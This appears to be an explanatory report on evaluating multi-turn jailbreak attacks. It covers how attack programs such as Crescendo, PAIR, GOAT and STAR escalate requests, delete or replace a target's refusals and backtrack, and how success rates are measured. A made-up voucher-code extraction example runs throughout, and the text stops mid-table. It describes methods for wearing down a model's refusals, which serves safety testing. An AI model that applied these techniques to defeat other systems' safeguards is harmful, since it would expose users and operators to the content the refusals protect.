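# Multi-turn attacks that remember refusals and backtrack, and how to evaluate models against them

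## What a multi-turn attack is and how it is measured

Companies that build and deploy large language models train or instruct them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Most early jailbreaks were a single carefully worded prompt. A multi-turn attack uses several messages, each of which can build on what the model has already written. Safety teams run these attacks against their own models to measure how often they succeed. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct methods in *SoK*, a type of security research review called a systematization of knowledge, using literature searches up to August 2026.

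The target is the model or deployed system being tested. The attacker is the person or program that writes messages meant to make the target break its rules. The judge is the person, model or rule that classifies each of the target's replies. In automated tests, all three are often language models. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply.

For example, an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model. In its instructions to the model, the shop includes a made-up voucher code, MAPLE-4417, and forbids the assistant to disclose it. The assistant is the target, the attacker tries to obtain the code, and the judge is a rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains the whole code.

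### The interaction loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, write one turn as

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

Here t is the turn number, q_t is the attacker's message at that turn, M is the target and r_t is its reply. The vertical bar means "given", and H_(t-1) is the history of every message and reply from turn 1 to turn t-1. Adding q_t and r_t to that history gives H_t, which the next turn uses. At the first turn, the history contains only the operator's standing instructions, if there are any.

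Suppose the attacker first asks the shop assistant whether the shop ever compensates customers with vouchers, and the assistant confirms that it does. The attacker then asks what a voucher code looks like and learns that it has five letters and four digits. The model computes its reply to the third message from that message and both earlier exchanges, so the same message might get a different reply without those exchanges. The reply might differ even with the same history, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Li and colleagues therefore write the reply as a draw from a probability distribution. Because of this randomness, a single run of an attack gives rather little information about any one task.

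The formula has no term for anything the model remembers from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface that programs use to call the company's Claude models, describes that interface as stateless, meaning the caller sends the full conversation with every request. The earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". So whoever controls the software that assembles the conversation history decides what the model receives.

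When a customer types into a shop's website, the software that sends the conversation to the model belongs to the shop. In a test that calls the model directly, it usually belongs to the attacker. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack program that relies on this control. The program deletes failed turns from the list it sends to the target (backtracking) but keeps its own notes on them (asymmetric memory). Both companies also offer ways to store the conversation on the server, which changes what an attacker can edit.

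### What a test of single prompts misses

Much safety testing still uses single-prompt tests, which stop the loop after its first turn. *HarmBench* is a widely used collection of harmful test requests, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that HarmBench evaluations usually treat the single turn as the unit. Researchers also use the same requests as goals for multi-turn attacks, so the limitation is the one-turn format, which leaves out everything that depends on H.

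It leaves out, for example, a goal that no single message states. An attacker could ask the shop assistant about the format of its codes, then whether the letters spell a word, then which seasonal theme the shop had in mind. Any customer might ask any of these questions, so a filter that reads each message separately has little basis for blocking one. Only someone who reads the whole exchange can see that the answers are gradually revealing a code.

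The conversation history can also change how the target responds to an open request. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave one copy of a model a harmful goal and the role of a persistent user, let it talk to a second copy, and had a classifier label every reply as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the prompt, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61% of sixth replies and 15 to 44% of fifty-first replies. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures may partly reflect the influence of earlier unsafe replies still in the history. The study covers three open-weight models, two starting prompts and one classifier, and Salmani and Lewis call it a proof of concept. It shows that a good first-turn score may not last, but not how fast safety declines in general.

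Li and colleagues tested whether the extra messages in a multi-turn attack simply give the attacker more tries. They put the same harmful questions to four models in three ways: directly, by repeating the request with small rewordings after each refusal, and by starting from safe related topics and raising the sensitivity step by step. They kept the second and third conditions at comparable length.

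| Target | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added between 2 and 6 percentage points, while escalation added at least 39. For this method and these models, the order and content of the messages mattered far more than their number. But the repeating attacker was weak, because it only reworded its request slightly and introduced no new context. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well an attacker would do if it used each refusal to decide what to try next.

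### Fixed scripts and adaptive attackers

A fixed script sends the same messages whatever the target replies. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 such scripts, each two to six messages long. Its six-message scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8% in the categories of harm where single prompts had worked worst. However, a different program wrote the single prompts, so the quality of the writing may account for part of the increase.

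An adaptive attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "static" and "interactive" for much the same distinction and describes the disadvantages of a script. If the shop assistant refuses the second of five scripted messages, the script still sends the third, which may presuppose an answer the assistant never gave. If the assistant discloses the code at the second message, the script still sends the other three, and the conversation may end in a refusal.

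Scripted and adaptive tests measure different things. A scripted test sends every target the same messages, so the attacker's luck and skill do not affect a comparison between models. The histories still diverge after the first turn, since each contains the target's own replies. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a set of recorded attacks on AI agents that operate a simulated control room, warns that replaying fixed messages does not estimate how vulnerable a target is to an attacker who adapts to it. An adaptive test comes closer to estimating this, but its result depends on both the attacker and the target, so a low success rate may mean either a robust target or a poor attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore treats the attacker model, the state of the interaction and the search budget as parts of the measurement.

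Some published methods combine the two approaches. Of the five attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, three plan their messages in advance but rewrite one when it fails. This report counts them as adaptive because the target's replies change what they send. The other two, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write every message during the conversation. Each attack was limited to 10 interactions, and three judges had to agree that it had succeeded. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo and X-Teaming had success rates of 67% and 60%, while the planned attacks had rates between 18% and 45%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better use of the target's replies may explain the difference, which is plausible, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

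### Refusals, partial answers and success

A turn is refused if the target declines or a filter blocks the exchange. Sometimes the interface marks the refusal. Anthropic's, for example, returns a stop reason of "refusal" and the policy category that triggered it. Otherwise, the judge has to recognise the refusal from the wording.

A partial answer gives the attacker some of what they want without meeting the success criterion. If the shop assistant refuses to reveal the voucher but mentions that it begins with MAPLE, the attacker has more than half of the characters, but the judge records the attack as a failure. A yes-or-no score omits this partial progress, so *ADVERSA* (2026) recommends scoring every round and reporting the whole course of a conversation.

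Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on whether the judge scores the latest reply or the entire history. Zhang and colleagues allow for both. If the assistant writes MAPLE in its second reply and 4417 in its fifth, no single reply contains the code, so under the shop's rule the attack counts as a failure even though the attacker has the voucher.

What counts as a successful attack also depends on which language model judges it. Song and colleagues had two judges assess attacks that used the same scripts against one DeepSeek model. One judge counted 83% of the scripts as successful on the first try, and the other counted 27%.

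### Attack success rate and query budget

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test tasks on which the judge counts the attack as successful. *TRACE* (2026) writes it as an average,

ASR = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

where N is the number of tasks and s_i is 1 if the attack succeeded on task i and 0 if it did not. ASR@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k separate runs succeeds. The query budget is the greatest number of messages the attacker may send to the target, and it includes messages that met a refusal and messages the attacker later deleted from the target's conversation.

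Suppose an evaluator builds ten versions of the shop assistant, each with its own instructions and code. Getting each code is one task. The same attacker makes three runs at each task, sending up to 20 messages per run and starting every run afresh.

| | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Share of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2, 5, 9 | 30% |
| Run 2 | 2, 5, 7 | 30% |
| Run 3 | 5, 8 | 20% |
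| At least one of the three runs | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 50% |

The first run gives an ASR@1 of 30%, and the average over all three runs gives 27%. Either figure is defensible if the evaluator says which it is. ASR@3 is 50%. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, a 27% chance of success per run would give an expected ASR@3 of about 61%, from 1 - (1 - 0.27)^3. The actual figure is lower because the successes cluster: the attack succeeded on task 5 in all three runs and never succeeded on five other tasks. Evaluators therefore have to measure ASR@3 with real runs rather than calculate it from ASR@1.

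The two rates also reflect different amounts of effort. At 20 messages per run, the attacker can send up to 20 messages per task under ASR@1 and 60 under ASR@3. Suppose the attacker got the code for task 9 with its twelfth message, after deleting four refused turns. That run used 12 messages, although only eight remain in the target's conversation. *TRACE* combines effort and success into one number by dividing the average effort per task by the ASR. If the first run used 15 messages per task on average, the attacker sent 15 / 0.3 = 50 messages for each disclosed code.

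Novikova and colleagues give every attack in their comparison 20 queries per run, counting deleted turns, and report both ASR@1 and ASR@5. With the larger of two attacker models, their method succeeded against GPT-4o on 24.4% of *HarmBench* tasks in one run and on 42.2% in five runs, which allow up to 100 queries per task.

Other studies use the same name for different measures. For their main figures, Feng and colleagues judge only the final reply of a run. They separately report a rate that counts a success on any of the first ten turns. A shop assistant that discloses the code in its third reply and refuses in its fifth and last would pass by the first measure and fail by the second. Song and colleagues report the share of scripts that succeed, not the share of distinct harmful goals, and their collection has about four scripts per goal.

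*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies differ in tasks, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. Limits alone can have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues cut X-Teaming's cap from 50 interactions to 10 and restricted its retries and restarts, its success rate against GPT-5 fell from 57% to 32%.

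## What the attacker and the target each remember after a refusal

Before running anything, an evaluator should decide whether a turn the target refuses stays in the target's conversation, and whether it stays in the attacker's record. Different choices produce different attacks, even with the same models and task.

### Editing refused messages by hand

Crescendo is an attack that opens with a harmless question and escalates gradually, with each message building on the model's last reply. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first tried it by hand on public chat systems, making at most four attempts per task. In most attempts, when the model refused a question, they edited the question and sent it again, which ChatGPT and Gemini let any user do. On services without an edit feature, they started over in a new chat.

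The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 listed combinations of system and task, although a filter then blocked the output in two of these. The limit of four attempts does not limit the number of edits within each attempt, so the success figures do not show how many refusals preceded each success.

Editing a refused request leaves the target with a different history than starting a new chat does. Suppose the shop assistant has confirmed that the shop issues vouchers and described the format of a code, but refuses to give the code itself. If the tester edits the refused request, the assistant still has both earlier exchanges when it answers the new version. In a new chat, the tester has to ask the first two questions again and may get different answers. Either way, the refusal disappears from the target's conversation while the tester remembers it. An evaluator cannot make a human tester forget,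 so manual tests that remove refusals always have asymmetric memory.

### Crescendomation's algorithm

Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages and acts as the judges. At the start of each run, the program creates an empty conversation for the target and an empty record for the attacker, and sets a count of refusals to zero. It then repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

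1. The attacker model reads the task, its record and the target's latest reply. It writes the next question and a short summary of that reply.
2. The program adds the question to the target's conversation, and the target replies.
3. The program adds the same question to the attacker's record.
4. A refusal judge decides whether the target declined or a content filter blocked the exchange.
5. If either happened and the count is below ten, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation, raises the count by one and begins the next round.
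6. Otherwise, it adds the reply to the target's conversation. One judge assesses whether the reply completes the task and a second checks the first one's reasoning. The program adds the assessment and the summary to the attacker's record.

After a refusal, the target's conversation contains neither the question nor the refusal. The attacker's record still contains the question, marked as refused by the target or blocked by a filter. The limit of ten retractions prevents the program from rephrasing the same question indefinitely.

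Russinovich and colleagues also ran the program against GPT-4 with limits of zero, five and ten retractions. With a limit of zero, every refusal stays in the target's conversation, so the experiment partly compares a target that sees its earlier refusals with one that doesn't. Without retractions, a request for political misinformation still succeeded in every run, but a request for an extremist manifesto was difficult. Doubling the number of rounds only partly made up for the lack of retractions.

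Microsoft distributes the attack in PyRIT, its open toolkit for testing AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, the program responds to a refusal by copying the conversation without its last turn and continuing in the copy. It keeps the original under the label "pruned", so the evaluator can still read the refused turn. By default, a run allows up to ten accepted turns plus ten retractions. After the tenth retraction, any further refusal stays in the target's conversation, and the attacker receives it like any other reply. A run can therefore start with only the attacker remembering refusals and end with the target remembering them too.

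Novikova and colleagues state that Crescendo's attacker sees the same shortened history as the target and so forgets the refused attempt. This contradicts both the algorithm in the Crescendo paper and Microsoft's code. The attacker prompt they print for their own version of Crescendo has fields for the task, the conversation history and the round number, but none for refused messages. Their comparison may therefore use an attacker that remembers less than the original one. An evaluator who reports results for "Crescendo" should say which version they ran.

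### Four arrangements of memory

Suppose the attacker asks the shop assistant whether the shop issues vouchers, then what a code looks like. The assistant answers both questions. The attacker then asks for the complete code, and the assistant replies that it cannot share codes in the chat and that the complaints team sends them by email. The table shows what each side has when the attacker writes its next message. In the last row, the attacker sent the same three messages but opened a new conversation for each. The assistant also has the shop's instructions in every case.

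| Arrangement | Target's conversation | Attacker's record |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the refusal | Voucher question, format question and refused request, with all three replies | The same three exchanges |
| Both sides lose the refusal | Voucher question and format question, with replies | The same two exchanges |
| Only the attacker keeps the refusal | Voucher question and format question, with replies | The same two exchanges, plus a note of the refused request |
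| Every attempt opens a fresh conversation | No earlier messages | A log of all three messages and replies |

If both sides keep the refusal, the target can still see what it has just declined, so a request for only the letters of the code may look like a second try at the same thing. GOAT, an attack program from Meta, adds every message and reply to both histories and deletes nothing (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*). The attacker's history also contains its observations on the conversation and its plan for the next message. An attack can do well without deleting refusals. GOAT succeeded against GPT-4-Turbo on 88% of 100 tasks in at least one of ten conversations, each with at most five turns.

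If neither the attacker nor the target keeps the refusal in its history, the attacker has only the information it had before it asked for the code. It has no record of the failed request, so its next message can differ from that request only by chance. Novikova and colleagues use this arrangement as a control in their experiments. It is a good control because it gives the attacker another try without new information.

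If only the attacker remembers the refusal, the assistant sees a customer who has asked two ordinary questions. The attacker knows that a request for the complete code has failed and can ask for something smaller. Crescendomation and the R³ attack program that Novikova and colleagues built both use this asymmetric memory.

The fourth arrangement comes from PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method for improving single prompts that *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it "without context or history", and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's log, and the attacker writes another prompt with an assessment of how it improves on the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues set the target's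 sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. A repeated prompt would usually get the same reply, so a success after several failures in one log mostly reflects the attacker's revisions.

When each message starts a fresh conversation, neither a refusal nor a helpful answer can affect the target's next reply. The attacker must put everything into one message, because if it asks for "the letters", the target has no earlier exchange to show which letters are meant. Crescendo cannot work this way because it relies on the target's earlier answers. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) list systems that keep no conversational history among those on which their program is ineffective.

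The arrangements also require different access to the target. To delete one turn and keep the rest, the attacker needs an edit function or control over the list of messages the model receives. To use fresh conversations, it only needs to be able to open new ones. An evaluator who wants to know what an ordinary customer could do should choose an arrangement the shop's website allows.

### Retrying, going back and restarting

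An attacker that backtracks can delete only the refused request and send another message from the same point. It can also return to an earlier turn by deleting accepted turns as well, or delete the whole conversation and restart.

How far the attacker backtracks matters when an accepted reply makes later refusals more likely. Suppose the assistant describes the code format and adds that it never reveals actual codes. If the attacker deletes only the refused request, that remark stays in the target's conversation. Going back one more turn removes the remark, but also the description of the format. Crescendomation only deletes the latest question, so it cannot undo an accepted reply that turns out to be unhelpful.

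The attacker in *Chain of Attack* (2024) can go on to the next turn, rewrite the current message or return to a previous turn. It chooses based on how close the target's reply is in meaning to the harmful goal, so it can backtrack even when the target hasn't refused. According to Zhang and colleagues, the program compares the current reply's similarity to the goal with that of the previous turn's reply and that of a reply generated without any conversation history. It goes on if the current value is higher than both, goes back if it is lower than both, and otherwise retries the current turn.

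For example, suppose the previous reply had a similarity of 0.5 and the reply without history has 0.4. If the current reply has 0.6, the attacker moves to the next turn. At 0.45 it retries, and at 0.3 it goes back. Comparing against the reply without history helps show whether the conversation so far is helping the attacker. It requires an extra reply, which should count toward the query budget if the target writes it.

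Under this rule, a refusal can count as progress, because a reply that declines to give a voucher code but discusses voucher codes at length may be close in meaning to the goal. An evaluator studying memory of refusals therefore needs a separate refusal judge, or at least a log of which replaced turns were refusals.

### What the attacker's record contains

"The attacker remembers the refusal" can mean that the attacker keeps the wording of its refused message, the target's reply, or a reason it inferred for the refusal. In the voucher example, the attacker asked for the complete code. The target refused but mentioned that the complaints team sends codes by email, which the attacker could use in its next message. The attacker might infer that the target refuses to give complete codes but will explain how the shop issues them.

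PAIR keeps the wording of each attempt and the target's reply, and leaves the attacker to work out why the attempt failed. R³ has a separate model write down the reason for each failure. In Crescendomation's published algorithm, the attacker can see the refusal when it writes the next question. In Microsoft's code, the attacker receives its refused message and an instruction to try a different approach, but not the refusal or the refusal judge's explanation. It receives the same notice whether the target declined or a filter blocked the exchange. It keeps its notes from earlier rounds, though, so refused wordings accumulate during a run.

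An attacker that keeps only the wording of its refused requests can miss a partial answer. Suppose the target refuses to give the code but mentions that it begins with MAPLE, and the refusal judge classifies the reply as a refusal. Microsoft's program deletes the turn before any judge has scored it for progress, then gives the attacker only the request that failed, so the attacker has no record of the five characters the target disclosed. The reply remains in the pruned conversation, so the evaluator can still find the disclosure by scoring pruned conversations afterwards.

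An inferred reason for a refusal may be wrong. The assistant might have refused because of the word "complete", because of the earlier question about the format, or because of randomness in generating that reply. If the attacker records the wrong reason, it may avoid a request that would have worked. Evaluators should therefore store the request's wording and the assistant's reply, even if the attacker sees only a summary, so that they can check the summary.

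### How far the memory reaches

An attacker's memory can last for one run, or carry over to later runs on the same task or to other tasks. Crescendomation's memory lasts for one run. Russinovich and colleagues usually ran it ten times per task, and the program cleared the attacker's record before each run. In a restart within a run, by contrast, the target's conversation begins again but the attacker keeps its record.

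PAIR's memory is even shorter. For each task, Chao and colleagues ran 30 parallel streams of up to three prompts, each with its own log. When the attacker writes the last prompt in a stream, its log therefore contains at most two failures and nothing from the other 29 streams. Chao and colleagues preferred many short streams to a few long ones, so PAIR's results in this configuration depend substantially on breadth of search as well as on memory.

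The manual Crescendo tests involve memory across runs on a task, because a person making a fourth attempt knows what happened in the first three. This is realistic, but it complicates ASR@k, which is based on separate runs. If the second run against the shop assistant starts with notes from the first, the two runs are not independent. Three runs with shared notes are closer to one long attack with two restarts, and an evaluator should report them that way.

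Memory across tasks lets an attacker reuse what worked for one goal when pursuing another. The planner in *PLAGUE* (2025), a research framework for multi-turn attacks, retrieves examples of successful past attacks and uses them to plan for a new goal. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, describes a similar feature in its Hydra tool. Its *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* says the tool keeps a memory for each scan, or batch of tests, so that later tests can reuse tactics that worked in earlier ones. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* adds that Hydra "remembers every refusal", but it mentions sharing only successful tactics across the scan, so it is unclear whether refusals also carry over between tests. Both documents are Promptfoo's descriptions of its own product, and neither gives measurements of how much the shared memory helps.

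Hydra's ability to remove a refusal from the target's history depends on where the conversation is stored. By default, Hydra sends the full conversation each time and can delete up to ten refused turns. If the user indicates that the target stores the conversation itself, Hydra sends only the newest message and sets the number of backtracks to zero. The refusal then stays in whatever history the target keeps, as well as in the attacker's memory.

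If the attacker remembers earlier tasks, the order of the tests affects the results. Suppose an evaluator tests ten versions of the shop assistant, and the attacker discovers on the second that asking for the letters and digits separately works. It can open with that tactic on the other eight, so a success on the tenth version is weak evidence of how that version would have fared if it had come first. Likewise, if the attacker's memory carries over from one model to the next, the second model faces a better-informed attacker. Evaluators can remove this advantage by clearing the memory between models, and they can measure the effect of memory kept between tasks by running the tasks in several random orders.

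## What removing a refused turn does to the target's next answer

A refusal can affect the target's later replies only while it is among the messages the target receives. Suppose the target refuses message q_t. If that turn stays in the conversation, the target answers the attacker's next message, q', from a history that includes the refusal:

r' = M(q' | H_t)

If the attacker deletes the turn, the target answers q' from the history as it stood before the refusal:

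r' = M(q' | H_(t-1))

With a stateless interface, the second formula is the one that would apply if the attacker had never sent q_t.

Suppose the shop assistant has refused to give the complete voucher code, and the attacker now asks for only the letters. Hypothetically, the assistant might disclose them 5% of the time with the refusal in its conversation and 20% of the time without it. If the attacker also deletes each new refusal, every try has the same 20% chance, and the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 - 0.8^5, or 67%. If the refusals stay, the conversation history differs on each try, so the chance of success may differ too.

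### Refusals left in the conversation

Experiments can test whether a visible refusal lowers the chance of a later answer. In the door-in-the-face persuasion technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this technique on nine models with 60 small requests, each repeated ten times per condition. The small request either opened the conversation, followed its matching large request, or followed a large request on another subject. The models did not refuse every large request; Claude Opus 5 refused about 82% of them.

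Seven of the nine models complied with the small request less often after an unrelated refusal than when the request came first. The two largest Opus models complied more often after the refusal. Deleting the only refused turn puts the target in the same position as one that receives the small request first, so deleting an unrelated refusal would help the attacker against seven of these models and hurt it against the other two.

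The refusal may not be responsible for the whole drop, because compliance also fell on all nine models when the earlier question was on a related subject and the model answered it. The experiment did not test an unrelated question that the model answered, so it cannot separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

Every model complied more often after refusing the matching large request than after either of the other kinds of earlier turn. An attacker who asks for the whole voucher code and then for its first letter may therefore gain less from deleting the refusal than the results for unrelated refusals suggest.

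Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform effect in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They took conversations that led up to a harmful request, kept the final message unchanged and inserted a stock refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance fell in every case, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening passage, although replacing the opening also removes context that may have helped the attacker.

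The two experiments are compatible because the attacker makes different requests after the refusal. In the door-in-the-face test, the attacker retreats to a smaller request, while in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment the attacker keeps pursuing the original one. An evaluator should expect the effect of a visible refusal to depend on the model and on how the next message relates to the refused one.

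Ordinary attack logs show a much larger gap. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages. The target refused the first message in 29% of conversations, and the attack succeeded in 6.64% of those, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. These averages imply a success rate of roughly 74% when the target did not refuse the first message. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal staying in the context. But targets probably refuse immediately on the goals they resist most strongly, which would be hard to reach even with the refusal deleted. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could copy each conversation at the point of refusal and continue it both with and without the refused turn.

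### Replacing a refusal instead of deleting it

STAR, the attack program that Li, Zhang and colleagues built for their study, replaces the target's refusals but keeps the requests that prompted them. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5. If the target refuses fully or in part, the program leaves the attacker's message in the target's conversation and stores a harmless stand-in reply after it. In the shop example, the assistant's conversation would show a request for the code followed by bland remarks about vouchers. Backtracking removes the request too. An evaluator should log the two edits separately, because a history that contains a forbidden request but no refusal may affect the target differently from one without the request.

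When a reply scores lower than the previous one, STAR also tries up to three other messages before it adds anything to the history. Without these retries, its success rate against Llama-3-8B fell by 19.7 percentage points. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the refusals that then remain in the conversation. But the attacker also lost its extra tries, and the experiment does not show how much of the drop that caused.

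### What the accepted turns contribute

Russinovich and colleagues measured how much earlier answered turns can affect a target's next reply, using a short Crescendo conversation against Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model. The goal was to get a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked about the history of swearing, the second asked about the history of that word, and the third asked for a paragraph using the word, which the message called "it". The researchers then left out messages and measured the probability that the reply would open with "Sure", which they took as a sign of compliance.

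| Messages in the conversation | Probability of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| First two, then a third that names the word | Under 1% |

Without the first message, compliance with the third fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. This is a reason to backtrack instead of restarting, since a restart discards the turns that made the final request acceptable. Even after the same two exchanges, a more explicit request almost always failed (last row). An attacker can delete that failed request, reword it and keep the first two exchanges.

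The experiment covers one conversation with one old model, and the first word of a reply only roughly indicates the rest. The target had also answered the missing messages, so the figures do not measure the effect of a refusal.

Russinovich and colleagues also added the target's second reply one sentence at a time, sending the third message after each addition. The target was more likely to comply as more of the reply was included, unless a sentence reminded it of the nature of the task, for instance by calling the word controversial. A warning inside a helpful answer may therefore have some of the effect of a refusal.

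### Measurements inside the models

Two studies looked for the effect of conversation history in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and a version trained with circuit breakers, a method meant to interrupt harmful output by changing the activity associated with it. They trained a classifier on this activity alone to tell harmful from harmless replies to single requests, and it was right at least 99.7% of the time on examples it had not seen.

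They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had written by hand, and varied how many of the most recent turns the model received with the final, harmful reply, keeping that reply's text fixed. The classifier tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens (words or pieces of words) harmful as the model received more turns. The sharpest drop usually came from adding just one turn before the last. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose considerably.

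Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing which parts the model had written. The results barely changed, so in these conversations the presence of the text mattered much more than its apparent author. Hiding the model's earlier replies when it wrote its final one raised the share of harmful final replies in some conversations and made little difference in others, where the attacker's messages presumably had more influence.

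Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some difference between single requests and long conversations other than harmfulness. Their experiment supports the idea that an accepted history makes a harmful reply look ordinary to the model. It only indirectly supports the idea that a refusal would undo this, because it varied the amount of history and did not test refusals.

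Li, Zhang and colleagues used a measure tied more closely to refusal, the value along a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had found to correspond to refusing. A high value goes with a refusal. In Llama-3-8B's final layer, the value was 2.35 for a direct harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about -0.01 after the third.

Nearly all of this change happened at the first turn, although they describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. At that turn, STAR softens the wording of the request and gives the model a role to play, so the first message probably explains more of the drop than the build-up of history does. Because STAR replaces refusals with stand-in replies, the values were measured with refusals absent. Rerunning the same conversations with the refusals left in would show how much removing them contributes.

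### The order of the requests

If the accepted turns help the attacker, it might only be because they make the conversation longer. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested this in *SoK*, first with the comparison in which gradual escalation did far better than repeating a refused request. They then sent seven models a series of preparatory questions, each labeled by how close it came to harm, before the harmful one. The series was the same length in every condition, and only the choice or order of the questions changed.

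| Target | Increasing severity | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that the organisation of the requests matters more than the length of the context or the number of queries. The Llama-3 results support this well, but the evidence from the other models is mixed. No schedule beat increasing the severity of the requests on any of the seven models, but repeating mild questions worked just as well on both Vicuna models, and random order worked just as well on Mistral.

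The best pace of escalation also varied by target. Equal steps gave the highest average success rate, 90%, but succeeded 68% of the time against Llama-3. Against that model, a schedule that paused after the first step and made its largest jump at the end succeeded 96% of the time and needed 130 queries instead of 262.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier passages of a conversation also lowered compliance with an unchanged final request. Backtracking keeps the accepted turns in their original order because it removes turns from the end. An attacker who instead removes a turn from the middle can leave a later message referring to deleted content.

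In the same experiment, however, the target complied less often when it received the last two passages than when it received only the last one.

### The effective horizon

An attacker may send many messages before it finds a sequence that works. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how many of those messages the target needs once the attacker has found them. They took an attack that had reached a certain score, dropped its earliest messages and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that still reaches the original score:

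H_eff = the smallest k for which v'_(j,k) ≥ v_j - ε

Here v_j is the judge's score at turn j of the original attack, and v'_(j,k) is the score when only the last k messages up to that turn are sent. The tolerance ε is the largest loss of score that still counts as recovering the result. H_eff / j is the share of messages that were needed.

The paper traces a successful five-message attack whose replies scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. When the fifth message was sent alone, the reply scored 4. When it was sent after the fourth message, the reply scored 5, as in the original attack. The fifth message therefore needed only one earlier turn to get the original score, so the effective horizon is 2 and its share of the five messages is 0.4.

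Wei and colleagues measured this for X-Teaming and for TROJail, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, using 200 harmful requests and at most five turns. Among successful attacks of three or more turns, the average share was about 0.5 to 0.6. A larger run with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, with an average share of 0.51. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68. A two-turn attack has a share of 0.5 if its last message works alone and 1 otherwise, so more than half of them worked with the last message alone.

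The pattern also held for failed attacks. In the larger run, Wei and colleagues looked at the best point of each failed attack that had reached a score of 4. The average share was 0.73 when that point came at the second turn and 0.53 when it came at the fifth.

Some of this apparent redundancy could be luck. The method tries several lengths and keeps the shortest that reaches the original score. Because the target's replies vary, one lucky reply can make the horizon look shorter than it usually is. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays. The result also depends on the judge and the tolerance. If no replay reaches the original score, the horizon is undefined.

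### Continuing a failed attack from a shorter history

An attacker can also use the effective horizon to backtrack more thoroughly, removing turns from the beginning of the conversation as well as the end. Wei and colleagues tested this with X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, another adaptive attack program, on 159 *HarmBench* tasks and six targets. Each attack had five turns and, if it failed, up to five more under each of three conditions. In the first, the attacker continued from the full failed conversation. In the second, it went back to the highest-scoring turn and kept everything before it. In the third, it went back to that turn but kept only the messages within the effective horizon.

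The table gives the increase in ASR, in percentage points, from the additional turns.

| Target | X-Teaming, full | X-Teaming, best turn | X-Teaming, shortened | ActorBreaker, full | ActorBreaker, best turn | ActorBreaker, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.2 | 15.7 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 27.7 |
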